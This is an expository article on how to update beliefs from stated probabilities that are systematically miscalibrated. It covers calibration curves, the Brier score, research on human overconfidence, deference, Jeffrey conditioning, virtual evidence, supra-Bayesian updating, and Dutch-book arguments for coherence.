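# Bayesian inference from miscalibrated confidence reports

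## Confidence reports and how miscalibration is measured

A confidence report is a number that a person, the reporter, states as the probability that a claim, or their own answer to a question, is true. Doctors give such numbers for diagnoses, engineers for the failure of a part, and forecasters for rain or a recession. Bayesian inference from miscalibrated confidence reports is the problem of how to learn from these numbers when they are systematically wrong. The agent is whoever hears the report and must decide how much to change their own opinion.

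Suppose a reporter says they are 90% sure of a claim, but an agent's records show that only 60 of the last 100 claims they gave that number were true. The agent would be ignoring this record if it assigned the claim a probability of 90%. It still has reason to use the report, since 60% may be higher than the probability it assigned to the claim before.

### Bayes' rule and the evidence in a report

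A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, the probability it gave the claim before hearing anything. The report is then a piece of evidence, like a thermometer reading, and its force depends on its likelihood: the probability that the reporter would say this number if the claim were true, set against the probability that they would say it if the claim were false. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1−p):

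posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the record covers 1,000 claims, half of them true, and the reporter said "90%" about 60 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. The likelihood of a "90%" report is then 60/500 = 12% if a claim is true and 40/500 = 8% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. An agent who began at even odds moves to odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. One who began at 20% (odds of 0.25) moves to odds of 0.375, or 27%. If the second agent had treated "90%" as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, it would have ended at 69%.

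Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), turn the multiplication into addition. The second-to-last update becomes −1.39 + 0.41 = −0.98, which is 27% again. On this scale, the literal reading of "90%" adds 2.20 and the reading based on the record adds 0.41, so a literal reader overstates the evidence more than fivefold. The error grows with each report. Two such reports, from reporters whose errors are independent, should move an agent from even odds to 69%, but an agent who reads them literally moves to almost 99%.

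### Calibration and discrimination

The calibration curve gives how often a reporter is right at each level of stated confidence. To build one, the agent sorts past reports into bins by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each bin against that confidence. For a perfectly calibrated reporter, the points lie on the diagonal. Any systematic departure from the diagonal is miscalibration. The reporter is overconfident if they are right less often than stated and underconfident if they are right more often.

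The reporter from the opening case might produce the following invented record on 500 quiz questions, each with two possible answers. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a pure guess would be right half the time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| 60% | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| 70% | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| 80% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

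Each bin needs a fair number of reports. With 100 answers in a bin, the standard error of the share that are correct is about 5 percentage points. With ten answers it is about 15, so finding that 60% were correct would hardly rule out that reports of 80% confidence are well calibrated.

A reporter's usefulness depends on discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is how well the reports separate true claims from false ones, whatever numbers the reporter uses. In a town where it rains on half of all days, forecaster A, who says "50%" every morning, is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who knows the climate. Forecaster B says "90%" before every wet day and "70%" before every dry day. B is badly calibrated, since it never rains after a "70%", but an agent who has noticed the pattern can tell exactly which days will be wet.

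The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts both qualities into one number. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a constant "50%" scores 0.25. For reports sorted into bins with one stated value each, the score splits exactly:

Brier score = calibration term − discrimination term + base-rate term

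The calibration term is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and the share right in its bin. The discrimination term is the average squared distance between each bin's share and the overall share f. Both averages weight each bin by its number of reports. The base-rate term, f(1−f), depends only on the events. Forecaster A scores 0 − 0 + 0.25, and forecaster B scores 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25. Both total 0.25, but B's entire loss comes from the calibration term, which an agent can eliminate by reinterpreting B's reports. Reinterpreting A's reports can't lower A's score, because they contain no information that discriminates between events.

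The quiz record above has a total score of 0.278, which is worse than always reporting 50%. The calibration term is 0.0325, and removing it would lower the score to about 0.2455. The discrimination term is below 0.001, so the reporter is overconfident and their reports also barely separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Recalibrating the reports would fix only the overconfidence.

### How far off people are

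One of the largest recent datasets comes from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation. Egan (2024), in *The UK is overconfident*, reports that 2,024 adults, a roughly representative sample, each judged 30 statements true or false and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%. On average they were 83% confident and 68% right. About 81% were overconfident by at least five points, 16% came within five points either way, and 3% were underconfident by at least five points. The average gap of 15 points is close to the one that a review of several hundred studies found in 2000. This gap is a cruder measure than a calibration curve because it compares only two averages. Someone who is overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom can have a gap of zero.

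People do worse when they state a range. In an interval task, the reporter gives a low and a high value that should contain the truth 90% of the time. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) reports that these intervals usually contain it only 40% to 60% of the time. In one example from a study of space debris, an expert estimated how many radar-tracked objects went into orbit in each of 26 years. The truth fell outside the expert's 90% interval 18 times, while a well-calibrated expert would be expected to miss two or three times. For one year, the interval ran from 162.5 to 347.5 and the true number was 823.

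Knowing a subject does not reliably prevent overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information-technology professionals and students in San Diego about the industry and the university, and found the experts about as overconfident as the novices. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed roughly five thousand 90% intervals that Roger Cooke and colleagues had compiled from experts on technical panels. According to Egan, 58% of those intervals contained the true value. Moore recounts in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* that American finance chiefs gave ranges meant to contain the stock market's return 80% of the time, but the return fell inside them less than a third of the time.

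Physicians and weather forecasters are the standard example of how much calibration depends on the setting. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, physicians gave probabilities of pneumonia as high as 88% where the actual rate was about 14%. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1984 that professional weather forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated. The usual explanation is that weather forecasters make many forecasts and soon learn how each came out, while physicians often don't.

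That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because economic forecasters also get regular feedback. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, found that forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Even forecasts made with complete certainty were right only two-thirds of the time. However, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, the uncertainty stated by forecasters in the same survey is on average in line with the size of their errors up to a year ahead, though not beyond that. The two findings need not conflict, because the first is based on how often forecasts were right and the second on the size of the errors. Even so, "economists are overconfident" is too general a finding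 for an agent to base a correction on.

Miscalibration also depends on how hard the question is. Among Egan's respondents, 54% knew that Will Smith won the 2022 Oscar for best actor, but average confidence was 74%. When asked whether Benedict Arnold was a president of the United States, 88% were right, but their confidence averaged only 78%. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In two-choice quizzes, the switch comes when about 75% of answers are right. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, found the same pattern with 410 people who solved anagrams for money. The participants were underconfident about the easy first level and overconfident about the harder levels that followed.

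Some of the confusion in this literature arises because "overconfidence" has three meanings, which Moore and Healy separate in *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008): overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too sure that a belief is accurate. On difficult tasks, people overestimate their scores but wrongly think they did worse than others. So a reporter who is modest about their rank may still state probabilities that are far too high.

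### Where the gap comes from, and what that means for correcting it

Recalibration, the obvious remedy, replaces a stated confidence with the probability that the reporter's calibration curve gives for it. This assumes that a curve based on past reports will hold for the next one. Whether it will depends on what caused the miscalibration, which psychologists have debated for decades.

Many explanations attribute miscalibration to errors of judgement. For example, people search memory for evidence that supports the answer they already favour, or they pay attention to how striking the evidence is and neglect how much of it there is. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, identified one such error in three experiments. They asked, for example, how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to commute, and had people spread probability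 over a set of time ranges. The answers were about as spread out as real commuting times. But a person who is unsure of the real distribution should spread the probability wider still, and people failed to do so even though they knew they were unsure. Recalibration can correct a bias like this if a reporter's distributions are too narrow by much the same factor each time, because the agent can then widen them by that factor.

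Some of the gap may come from how the questions were chosen. Quiz writers like surprising facts, on which sensible rules of thumb fail. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) compared 95 sets of results from ordinary quizzes with 35 in which researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined domain, such as all countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both. People got 64% right on the ordinary quizzes and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from 9 points to 1. Egan doesn't mention drawing his questions at random, so by this standard his 15-point gap comes from selected questions. An agent who learned a calibration curve from trick questions and applied it to everyday claims would overcorrect.

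Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) had already argued in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* that randomly sampling questions does not remove overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues' own review partly supports this. When they matched random and selected questions for difficulty, at 65% correct, overconfidence was still 5 points on the random questions, compared with 10 on the selected ones.

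A less intuitive cause is random error. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that noise alone can look like overconfidence. Suppose a reporter's private probabilities are perfectly calibrated, at 60% for half the claims and 80% for the other half. The reporter states the private number half the time, and otherwise slips 20 points up or down with equal chance. The average report is 70% and so is the share of true claims, so there is no bias overall. But every "100%" is an 80% claim with an upward slip, so claims reported at "100%" are true only 80% of the time. Claims reported at "80%" are a mix of accurately reported 80% claims and 60% claims with an upward slip, and 73% of them are true. Every "40%" is a 60% claim with a downward slip, so claims reported at "40%" are true 60% of the time.

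The same kind of data can also show underconfidence. If a researcher groups claims by their true probability and averages the reports for each group, the reports for nearly certain claims are too low on average, because reports near the top of the scale have more room to err downward than upward. Erev and colleagues found both overconfidence and underconfidence in each of three datasets by changing the method of analysis.

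Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of this noise from almost 40,000 answers. The typical error was about 14 percentage points, enough by itself to produce 6 points of overconfidence on questions that people answer at chance and 6 points of underconfidence on questions that everyone gets right. They also note that because overconfidence is confidence minus the share right, a group that gets more answers right by luck also appears less overconfident. In their random-question data, each 10-point rise in the share right went with a 6-point fall in overconfidence. After corrections for the noise and for this built-in link, the fall was 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

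On this evidence, much of the hard–easy effect in two-choice quizzes is an artefact. But the review covers only these quizzes and does not refute the interval results. Harvey (1997) also objects that those who blame random error use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

When reports are noisy, the correct recalibration depends on the mix of claims. In the invented example, "80%" should become 73% only while the two kinds of claim are equally common. If the next batch contains only 60% claims, the same "80%" should become 60%, even though the reporter has not changed. Relabelling a single report cannot recover the private number behind it. Asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers would help, as long as the errors are independent.

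People may also use the scale differently, so that one reporter's "90%" expresses the same degree of belief as another's "70%". In pooled data this variation has the same effect as random error, but an agent with a separate record for each reporter can remove it. There is good evidence that experts differ in lasting ways. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, took 49 panels with 530 experts and randomly reshuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If differences in performance were luck, the shuffled panels should have resembled the real ones, but they differed at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion. Those differences could reflect knowledge as much as habits with numbers, and it is unclear how well a person's calibration curve from one task applies to others. Li (2024),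 in a conference poster, reports that overestimation of one's own performance was not stable across tasks such as baseball forecasting and guessing weights, while excessive certainty might be, depending on how the researcher elicits it.

Finally, a reporter may believe 60% and say "90%" on purpose. This explains little of the quiz data, since Egan's respondents, for instance, received the same fee whatever they answered. It is harder to rule out for a physician who fears a missed pneumonia more than a needless X-ray and so has a reason to state a high number. On a calibration curve, this looks the same as bad judgement. Such a reporter can also react to being corrected (a later section deals with the incentives). If the reporter learns that "90%" now counts as 60% and switches to "99%", the old curve is out of date. Clemen and Lichtendahl cite the statistician Leonard Savage's warning that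 an expert who suspects the listener of discounting the reports may start an escalation. They admit that they have no strong counterargument, though they believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated.

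## Three ways to update on a stated probability

When a reporter says "90%", an agent can update in three ways, depending on how it interprets the number. It can adopt 90% as the best available answer, treat the number as a measure of how strong the reporter's evidence is, or treat it as a statement that this reporter makes more often about true claims than about false ones.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 30% to a claim H, such as that a patient has pneumonia, and a doctor then reports 90%. For the last rule, the agent also needs to know how often the doctor reports 90% for patients with and without pneumonia. This doctor does so for 40% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't.

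| Rule | Implied likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference: adopt the reported number | 21 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Virtual evidence: use 0.9/0.1 as the likelihood ratio | 9 | 3.86 | 0.79 |
| Report as observation: use 0.4/0.2 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. An agent who defers ignores them, but moving from odds of 0.43 to odds of 9 requires a likelihood ratio of 21, so the agent is treating the report as very strong evidence. The three answers differ because each rule is right for a different kind of reporter.

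### Deference and Jeffrey conditioning

Deference makes sense if the reporter knows everything the agent knows. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) defines an expert as someone who shares the agent's view of the world but knows everything the agent knows and more, so the agent would adopt the expert's opinion on hearing it. The agent then no longer needs its own 30%, because the expert has already taken into account whatever it was based on.

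If the doctor is well calibrated, so that nine in ten of the "90%" patients turn out to have pneumonia, an agent with no other information should move to 90%. But an agent who has seen a laboratory result that the doctor hasn't would ignore that result by copying the doctor. Deferring would be justified only if nine in ten of the "90%" patients with that result also had pneumonia.

A Bayesian's prior must equal the average of the posteriors it expects to reach. An agent that starts at 30% and plans to defer to any number the doctor states must therefore expect those numbers to average 30%. If the agent knows that the doctor gives most such patients 80% or more, its plan to defer contradicts its prior. The next section describes bets that can exploit such contradictions.

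Changing the probability of one claim leaves the agent's other beliefs out of step. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey supplied the usual repair while working on a different problem. Someone inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away 70% sure that it is green, 25% sure that it is blue and 5% sure that it is violet. They can't name any fact that they learned for certain, so Bayes' rule has nothing to work on. Jeffrey took the new probabilities as given and worked out their effect on every other belief. For a claim H with new probability r, and any other claim Y, the formula is

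new P(Y) = P(Y | H) × r + P(Y | not H) × (1 − r)

Suppose the agent thinks a patient with pneumonia has a 60% chance of a long hospital stay and a patient without it has a 10% chance. At a 30% probability of pneumonia, the chance of a long stay is 25%. If the agent defers to the doctor's 90%, the chance rises to 55%.

This procedure, Jeffrey conditioning, applies only if the conditional probabilities (here the 60% and the 10%) stay the same after the report. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) states this condition. A report can violate this condition if, for example, the doctor's "90%" reveals that the X-ray looked bad. A bad X-ray makes a long stay more likely even if the cause isn't pneumonia, so the 10% should then rise too.

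### Virtual evidence and the reporter's prior

In 1988, the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed virtual evidence, a different way to treat uncertain evidence. The method adds an imaginary observation to the agent's model and specifies only its likelihood ratio. The agent then multiplies its prior odds by this ratio. When the evidence is a confidence report r, the ratio is the reported odds, r/(1−r).

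*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares the two methods on a medical test. The disease affects 1% of people, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. Jeffrey conditioning gives a 12% probability of disease, and virtual evidence gives 3%. These answers differ mostly because the methods assign different probabilities to a positive result. That probability was about 6% before the reading. Jeffrey conditioning sets it to 80%, while virtual evidence multiplies its odds by four, which raises it only to 20%.

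Whether 80% or 20% is right depends on what the person meant. If they had already allowed for how rare positive results are, the agent should adopt the 80% without allowing for the rarity again. If they were describing only how clear the mark looked, the agent still has to combine their report with the 6% base rate. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) analyses both Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, it attributes their difference to how one specifies the evidence. Jeffrey's rule requires the effect of the evidence on belief once accepted, while Pearl's method requires only the strength of the evidence.

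Munk, Mead and Wood (2023), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, propose going by the wording. A statement that gives the probability of something calls for Jeffrey's rule. A statement that one possibility is twice as likely as another to explain the evidence calls for virtual evidence. They offer this as a guideline, and *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) concludes that there is still no definitive account of when to use which rule. For confidence reports, though, the guideline exposes a real problem with virtual evidence. A person who says "I'm 90% sure" is normally stating a conclusion, and the conclusion includes the prior they started from:

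reported odds = reporter's prior odds × likelihood ratio of the reporter's evidence

Virtual evidence multiplies the agent's odds by this whole product, so it counts the reporter's prior as evidence. The error is easiest to see when the reporter has no evidence. An agent with a probability of 30% hears the same figure from a colleague who knows nothing more. The agent has learned nothing about the patient, but virtual evidence lowers its probability to 16%. Only a report of 50% would leave that probability unchanged.

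To correct for this, the agent can divide the reported odds by the reporter's prior odds. If the doctor began at 50%, the report of 90% reflects evidence of 9 to 1, and 79% is the correct posterior. If the doctor began at 30%, as the agent did, the evidence must have been 21 to 1, and the agent should end at 90%, the same as if it had deferred. If the doctor began at 80%, perhaps after years on a ward full of pneumonia patients, the evidence was only 2.25 to 1, and the agent should end at 49%. This calculation still assumes that the doctor weighed the evidence correctly and that the doctor's evidence is independent of the agent's, given whether the patient has pneumonia. If both have looked at the same X-ray, the agent counts that evidence twice.

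In some settings the reporter leaves the prior out on purpose. Bergstra (2016), in *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference*, analyses a forensic expert who gives a court a likelihood ratio instead of a probability of guilt, so that the court can apply its own prior. If the expert says that the evidence is nine times as probable if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent, a court that starts with a 30% probability of guilt should move to 79%, provided that the expert's ratio is sound.

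### The report as an observation

The remaining rule uses the likelihoods of the report, as the previous section did with a record of past claims, so it doesn't require trusting the number. If 300 of 1,000 patients like this one have pneumonia, and the doctor says "90%" for 120 of them and for 140 of the other 700, then 120 of the 260 patients given a "90%" have the disease, or 46%. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods, 40% to 20%, matters. If the doctor said "90%" for just 4% of the patients with pneumonia and 2% of those without it, the probability of pneumonia after a "90%" would still be 46%.

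These likelihoods are closely related to the calibration curve. Let c be the share of claims that were true among those the reporter gave the number r, and let f be the share of true claims in the whole record. Bayes' rule, applied within the record, gives

likelihood ratio of the report r = c/(1−c) ÷ f/(1−f)

The formula shows when the other two rules are right. For a perfectly calibrated doctor, c is 90% at a report of 90%, but how far the agent should move still depends on how common pneumonia was among the patients in the record. If 30% of them had it, the likelihood ratio is 21, and an agent whose own 30% is simply that base rate ends at 90%, the same answer as deference. If half of them had it, the ratio is 9, and an agent who reached 30% through separate evidence about this patient ends at 79%, the same answer as virtual evidence.

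*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) mentions recalibration as a common suggestion for dealing with poorly calibrated forecasters. The same limitation applies to it, because recalibrating means deferring to a corrected number. If half of the doctor's recorded patients had pneumonia and a report of "90%" has a likelihood ratio of 2, then two-thirds of the "90%" patients had it, and recalibration turns "90%" into 67%. An agent whose own evidence points to 30% should end at 46% instead. Recalibration removes the doctor's bias, but the agent still has to combine the result with its own evidence.

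### Why a known distortion costs nothing

Because the agent uses only the likelihoods, it could replace the doctor's numbers with letters or colours and reach the same conclusions. It follows that some miscalibration is harmless. Suppose the reporter privately believes s but says g(s), where g is one-to-one, meaning that different private numbers always produce different reports. The reporter then says g(s) in exactly the cases where the private number is s. The probability of hearing g(s) if H is true equals the probability of the private number s if H is true, and likewise if H is false. The likelihood ratio is the same, and so is the posterior. (When reports vary continuously, the agent uses probability densities. The distortion changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels.)

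The extreme case is a doctor with a reversed scale, who says "10%" whenever the doctor in the example would have said "90%". An agent who defers drops from 30% to 10%, and one who uses virtual evidence drops below 5%, so both move in the wrong direction. An agent who knows about the reversal uses the fact that this doctor says "10%" for 40% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without, and ends at 46% as before.

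A distortion does lose information when it gives different states of mind the same number. Suppose the doctor in the example says "90%" in two situations, when the X-ray clearly points to pneumonia and when the patient merely resembles a recent case. The first occurs with 30% of pneumonia patients and 5% of the others, and the second with 10% and 15%. Together they make up the 40% and 20% of the example. If the doctor used any two different numbers, the agent's probability of pneumonia would rise to 72% on hearing the first and fall to 22% on hearing the second. Since the doctor says "90%" both times, the agent ends at 46% in either case, and it can't tell the two situations apart even if it knows the doctor's habits.

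Rounding has the same effect, and overconfidence can make it worse near 0% and 100%. A reporter who doubles their log-odds turns a private 90% into 98.8% and a private 93% into 99.4%. If the reporter then rounds to whole percentages, both become 99%. Poor discrimination is a more basic problem because no rescaling can fix it.

The agent also has to know how the reports are distorted. Suppose the example doctor says "90%" about 40% of pneumonia patients and 20% of the others, and these rates are swapped for "10%". An agent who thinks the doctor's scale is equally likely to be normal or reversed should expect to hear "90%" about 30% of patients in each group, so hearing it shouldn't change the agent's probability of pneumonia. Miscalibration is therefore a problem mainly when the agent doesn't know what form it takes.

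### The supra-Bayesian approach and its burden

Decision analysts have long treated an expert's opinion as data in this way. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), Morris presented what he called the first theory of using experts wholly consistent with the subjective view of probability. A decision-maker encodes what they know about an expert, then uses Bayesian inference to incorporate the expert's opinion into their own. The approach is usually called supra-Bayesian, a name that comes from a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa (Roussos, *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, 2020).

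Later work looked for cases in which the calculation is simple. *Combining Expert Judgments*, a 1977 sequel to Morris's article, proved that when a single calibrated expert gives a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, the decision-maker should multiply their own prior by the expert's probabilities and rescale the result to add up to one. This has the same form as virtual evidence. According to Roussos, Simon French examined in 1980 how a real person might carry out supra-Bayesian updating and how this could suggest plausible simplifications. Dennis Lindley noted in 1982 that in some cases the procedure reduces to deference. He called such an expert "probability calibrated" for the listener, so calibration in this sense depends on the listener's beliefs as well as the expert's record.

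The simple cases depend on strong assumptions. Morris later derived the multiplicative rule from axioms to avoid assessing a complicated likelihood. A 1986 reply, *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, objected that the rule gives the decision-maker no way to express how much their own assessment and the expert's depend on each other. It argued that calibrating the expert properly requires the same complicated assessment Morris had hoped to avoid. Another reply in the same issue, *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, rejected one of the axioms because it led to a conflict between the discrete and continuous cases.

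The standard objection to the supra-Bayesian approach is that it requires too many likelihoods. If a reporter uses only the eleven values from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the listener must specify 20 likelihoods, ten for true claims and ten for false ones. The eleventh in each set follows because the set adds up to one. Two such reporters can produce 121 pairs of reports, and because their errors may be related, the listener must specify 240 likelihoods. Roussos adds that people often hear reports on matters they have never considered, such as when a weather app unexpectedly shows a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. Hardly anyone has a prior for that hurricane, let alone an opinion on how likely the app was to show 30% if the hurricane was coming.

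A Bayesian can reply that the theory describes rational opinions and doesn't require anyone to do the calculations, just as catching a ball requires no conscious trigonometry. Roussos finds this reply reasonable for a theory that interprets how real people behave, but leaves open whether it works for one that sets a standard for judging their beliefs. He is interested in advice for policymakers, however, and they can't follow a procedure without its inputs.

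A more practical reply is to assume a simple shape for the likelihoods. Suppose a reporter's stated log-odds follow a bell curve centred on 1.5 (a report of 82%) for true claims and on 0.5 (62%) for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1.3 in both cases. These three numbers replace the whole list. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for stated log-odds x is 0.59 × (x − 1). A report of "90%", where x is 2.20, has a likelihood ratio of about 2, as in the running example. A report of "73%" is neutral, and "60%" counts against the claim, because this reporter usually states a higher probability when a claim is true. An agent can fit the three numbers to a reporter using a record of outcomes (a later section explains how). They are still hard to choose for reporters with no record, and the bell curve itself may be wrong.

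### Deference as a way of revising beliefs

Roussos has two further objections to how the supra-Bayesian treats a good expert. First, the answer depends on the listener's prior, even when the listener knows nothing about hurricanes. Second, the expert's probability affects the answer only through the listener's opinion of how likely the expert was to state it, although it seems that one's own probability ought to be close to an expert's.

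The first complaint is weaker when the report is strong evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, priors of 10% and 50% both lead to posteriors above 99%. The second complaint has some merit if the reporter is an ideal expert, but none if the reporter is miscalibrated. The agent in the example gets a sensible answer from a doctor with a reversed scale because the agent does not defer to the stated number.

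Roussos's alternative keeps deference but models it differently. Philosophers usually model deference as a set of priors in which the probability of H given a report of r is always r, so the agent still needs beliefs about every possible report. Roussos takes reports out of the model, much as Jeffrey did with the look of the cloth. A report imposes a condition on the agent's new beliefs, such as "the probability of H is now 0.9", and the agent adjusts everything else as little as possible. When the condition is a plain probability, this adjustment is Jeffrey conditioning.

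This allows for reports that the other rules handle awkwardly. In one of his examples, a woman with a 4% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer learns from a doctor that the risk is about 23% for people with a certain mutation, which one person in a thousand has. She adopts 23% as her risk conditional on having the mutation and leaves her chance of having it at one in a thousand, so her overall risk stays at about 4%. The method also works for claims the agent had never thought of. Someone who considered only rain and sunshine, and thought them equally likely, can accept the app's 30% for a hurricane and keep the other two equal, at 35% each.

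The method has no good way to handle disagreement between experts, as Roussos acknowledges. An agent who defers to one expert's 90% and then to another's 60% ends at 60%, but ends at 90% if the order is reversed. Adopting the latest report is sensible when a single expert has changed their mind, but not when two experts disagree. Virtual evidence and the supra-Bayesian rule give the same result in either order.

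Miscalibration is a more serious difficulty here. Roussos concedes that deferring to an uncalibrated expert means treating them as if they were calibrated. He defends this by arguing that we don't know how the expert's numbers differ from the frequencies, and should still expect to do better by deferring than by keeping our prior. That is probably true for many experts, but not for the quiz reporter in the previous section. An agent who copied that reporter's numbers would get a worse Brier score than one who always said 50%, and the record clearly showed the direction of the error.

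An agent could combine the two approaches by adopting the recalibrated number, so that when the doctor says "90%", the agent assigns a probability of 67%. This is a reasonable shortcut for someone who knows little about the subject and a fair amount about the reporter. Like the supra-Bayesian rule, it requires a record of the reporter's past claims, but it discards whatever evidence led to the agent's initial 30%.

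## When updating on biased reports is coherent and when it is not

An agent's beliefs are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability and are updated by conditioning on evidence. An agent that breaks these rules will accept a set of bets that each look fair to it but together guarantee a loss. Biased reports never force an agent to be incoherent, but some natural ways of correcting them do.

### Conditioning on a report

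To update coherently, the agent needs a joint prior over the claim H, the report r and the reporter model M, which is a hypothesis about how the reporter's numbers depend on the truth. Once the agent hears r, its new probability for H is

P(H | r) = Σ P(H | r, M) × P(M | r)

where the sum runs over all the reporter models. The agent works out what the report would mean under each model, then averages the answers, weighting each model by its probability after the report.

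Suppose the agent gives a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia and has never met the doctor. It considers two models of the doctor equally likely. In the informative model, the doctor behaves like the one in the previous section, saying "90%" for 40% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. In the alarmist model, the doctor says "90%" for 60% of patients whether they have pneumonia or not. When the doctor says "90%", the chance of pneumonia is 46% under the informative model and still 30% under the alarmist model. The report is also evidence about the doctor, because an alarmist says "90%" far more often. The probability of the informative model therefore falls from 50% to 30%, and averaging the two models with these updated weights gives a 35% chance of pneumonia. An agent that kept the models equally likely would wrongly get 38%.

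This calculation does not require the doctor to be calibrated, honest or even coherent. The answer is a conditional probability from one joint distribution, and such probabilities always obey the axioms of probability.

The usual argument for changing one's mind this way is a Dutch book, a set of bets that exploits anyone who plans to do otherwise. Suppose the agent's prior implies a 35% chance of pneumonia if the doctor says "90%", as above, but the agent plans to defer and adopt 90%. A bettor who knows the plan can use a ticket that pays $100 if the patient has pneumonia:

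1. Before the doctor speaks, the bettor buys the ticket from the agent for $35, on the condition that the sale lapses unless the doctor says "90%".
2. The bettor also sells the agent a side bet that pays $55 if the doctor says "90%". The agent thinks this has a 43% chance of happening, so it pays $23.65.
3. If the doctor says "90%", the agent now values the pneumonia ticket at $90, and the bettor sells it back at that price.

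If the doctor says "90%", the agent loses $55 on the ticket and the side bet pays $55, so the agent's net loss is the $23.65 it paid for the side bet. If the doctor says anything else, the sale is cancelled and the side bet pays nothing, so the agent again loses $23.65. If the agent had planned to adopt a number below 35%, the bettor would have reversed the trades.

An agent who plans to move to 35% is safe from a guaranteed loss. Every price it will accept, now or later, equals the bet's expected value under its present prior, so its expected gain against any betting strategy is zero. If it lost in every case, its expected gain would be negative. The argument doesn't require that such a bettor exist, because it is a test of whether an agent's prior and plan set two different prices for the same bet.

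Coherence is a much weaker property than accuracy. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, though their forecasts should prove wrong within days. Similarly, an agent who is wrongly certain that the doctor's scale is reversed can condition flawlessly on every report and still update in the wrong direction each time. The next section examines such agents, whose model of the reporter is false.

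### Correcting numbers one at a time

Few people have a joint prior, so a common shortcut is to decide how overconfident a reporter is and shrink each number they state. Suppose an engineer says that a breakdown was caused by the motor with probability 0.6, a sensor with probability 0.3 and the wiring with probability 0.1. An agent who thinks the engineer is overconfident halves the log-odds of each number, which pulls it towards 50%. The corrected numbers are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25, which add up to 1.20. An agent who believed all three would pay $120 for three tickets, one on each cause, that each pay $100 if that cause is correct, even though only one can pay out.

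A better choice of curve can't solve this. Suppose a fixed curve c replaces each stated probability p by c(p), a number between 0 and 1. Suppose also that c(0) = 0, and that whenever three stated numbers add up to 1, the corrected numbers do too. Then c must leave every number unchanged:

- Apply the curve to 1, 0 and 0. Since c(0) = 0, it follows that c(1) = 1.
- Apply it to x, 1−x and 0. This gives c(x) + c(1−x) = 1.
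- Apply it to x, y and 1−x−y. This gives c(x) + c(y) + c(1−x−y) = 1. By the previous step, c(1−x−y) = 1 − c(x+y), so c(x+y) = c(x) + c(y).
- Since n copies of 1/n add up to 1, c(1/n) = 1/n. Adding k of these gives c(k/n) = k/n, so the curve leaves every fraction unchanged.
- Because c is never negative and c(x+y) = c(x) + c(y), the curve never falls as p rises. Any other number p lies between fractions as close to it as one likes, and c(p) must lie between the same fractions, so c(p) = p.

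Without the condition c(0) = 0, a few other curves also produce probabilities that sum to 1. For example, moving every number a quarter of the way towards 1/3 turns the engineer's report into 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. But this rule gives an 8% chance to a cause that the engineer has ruled out, and the results no longer sum to 1 if the engineer lists two or four causes.

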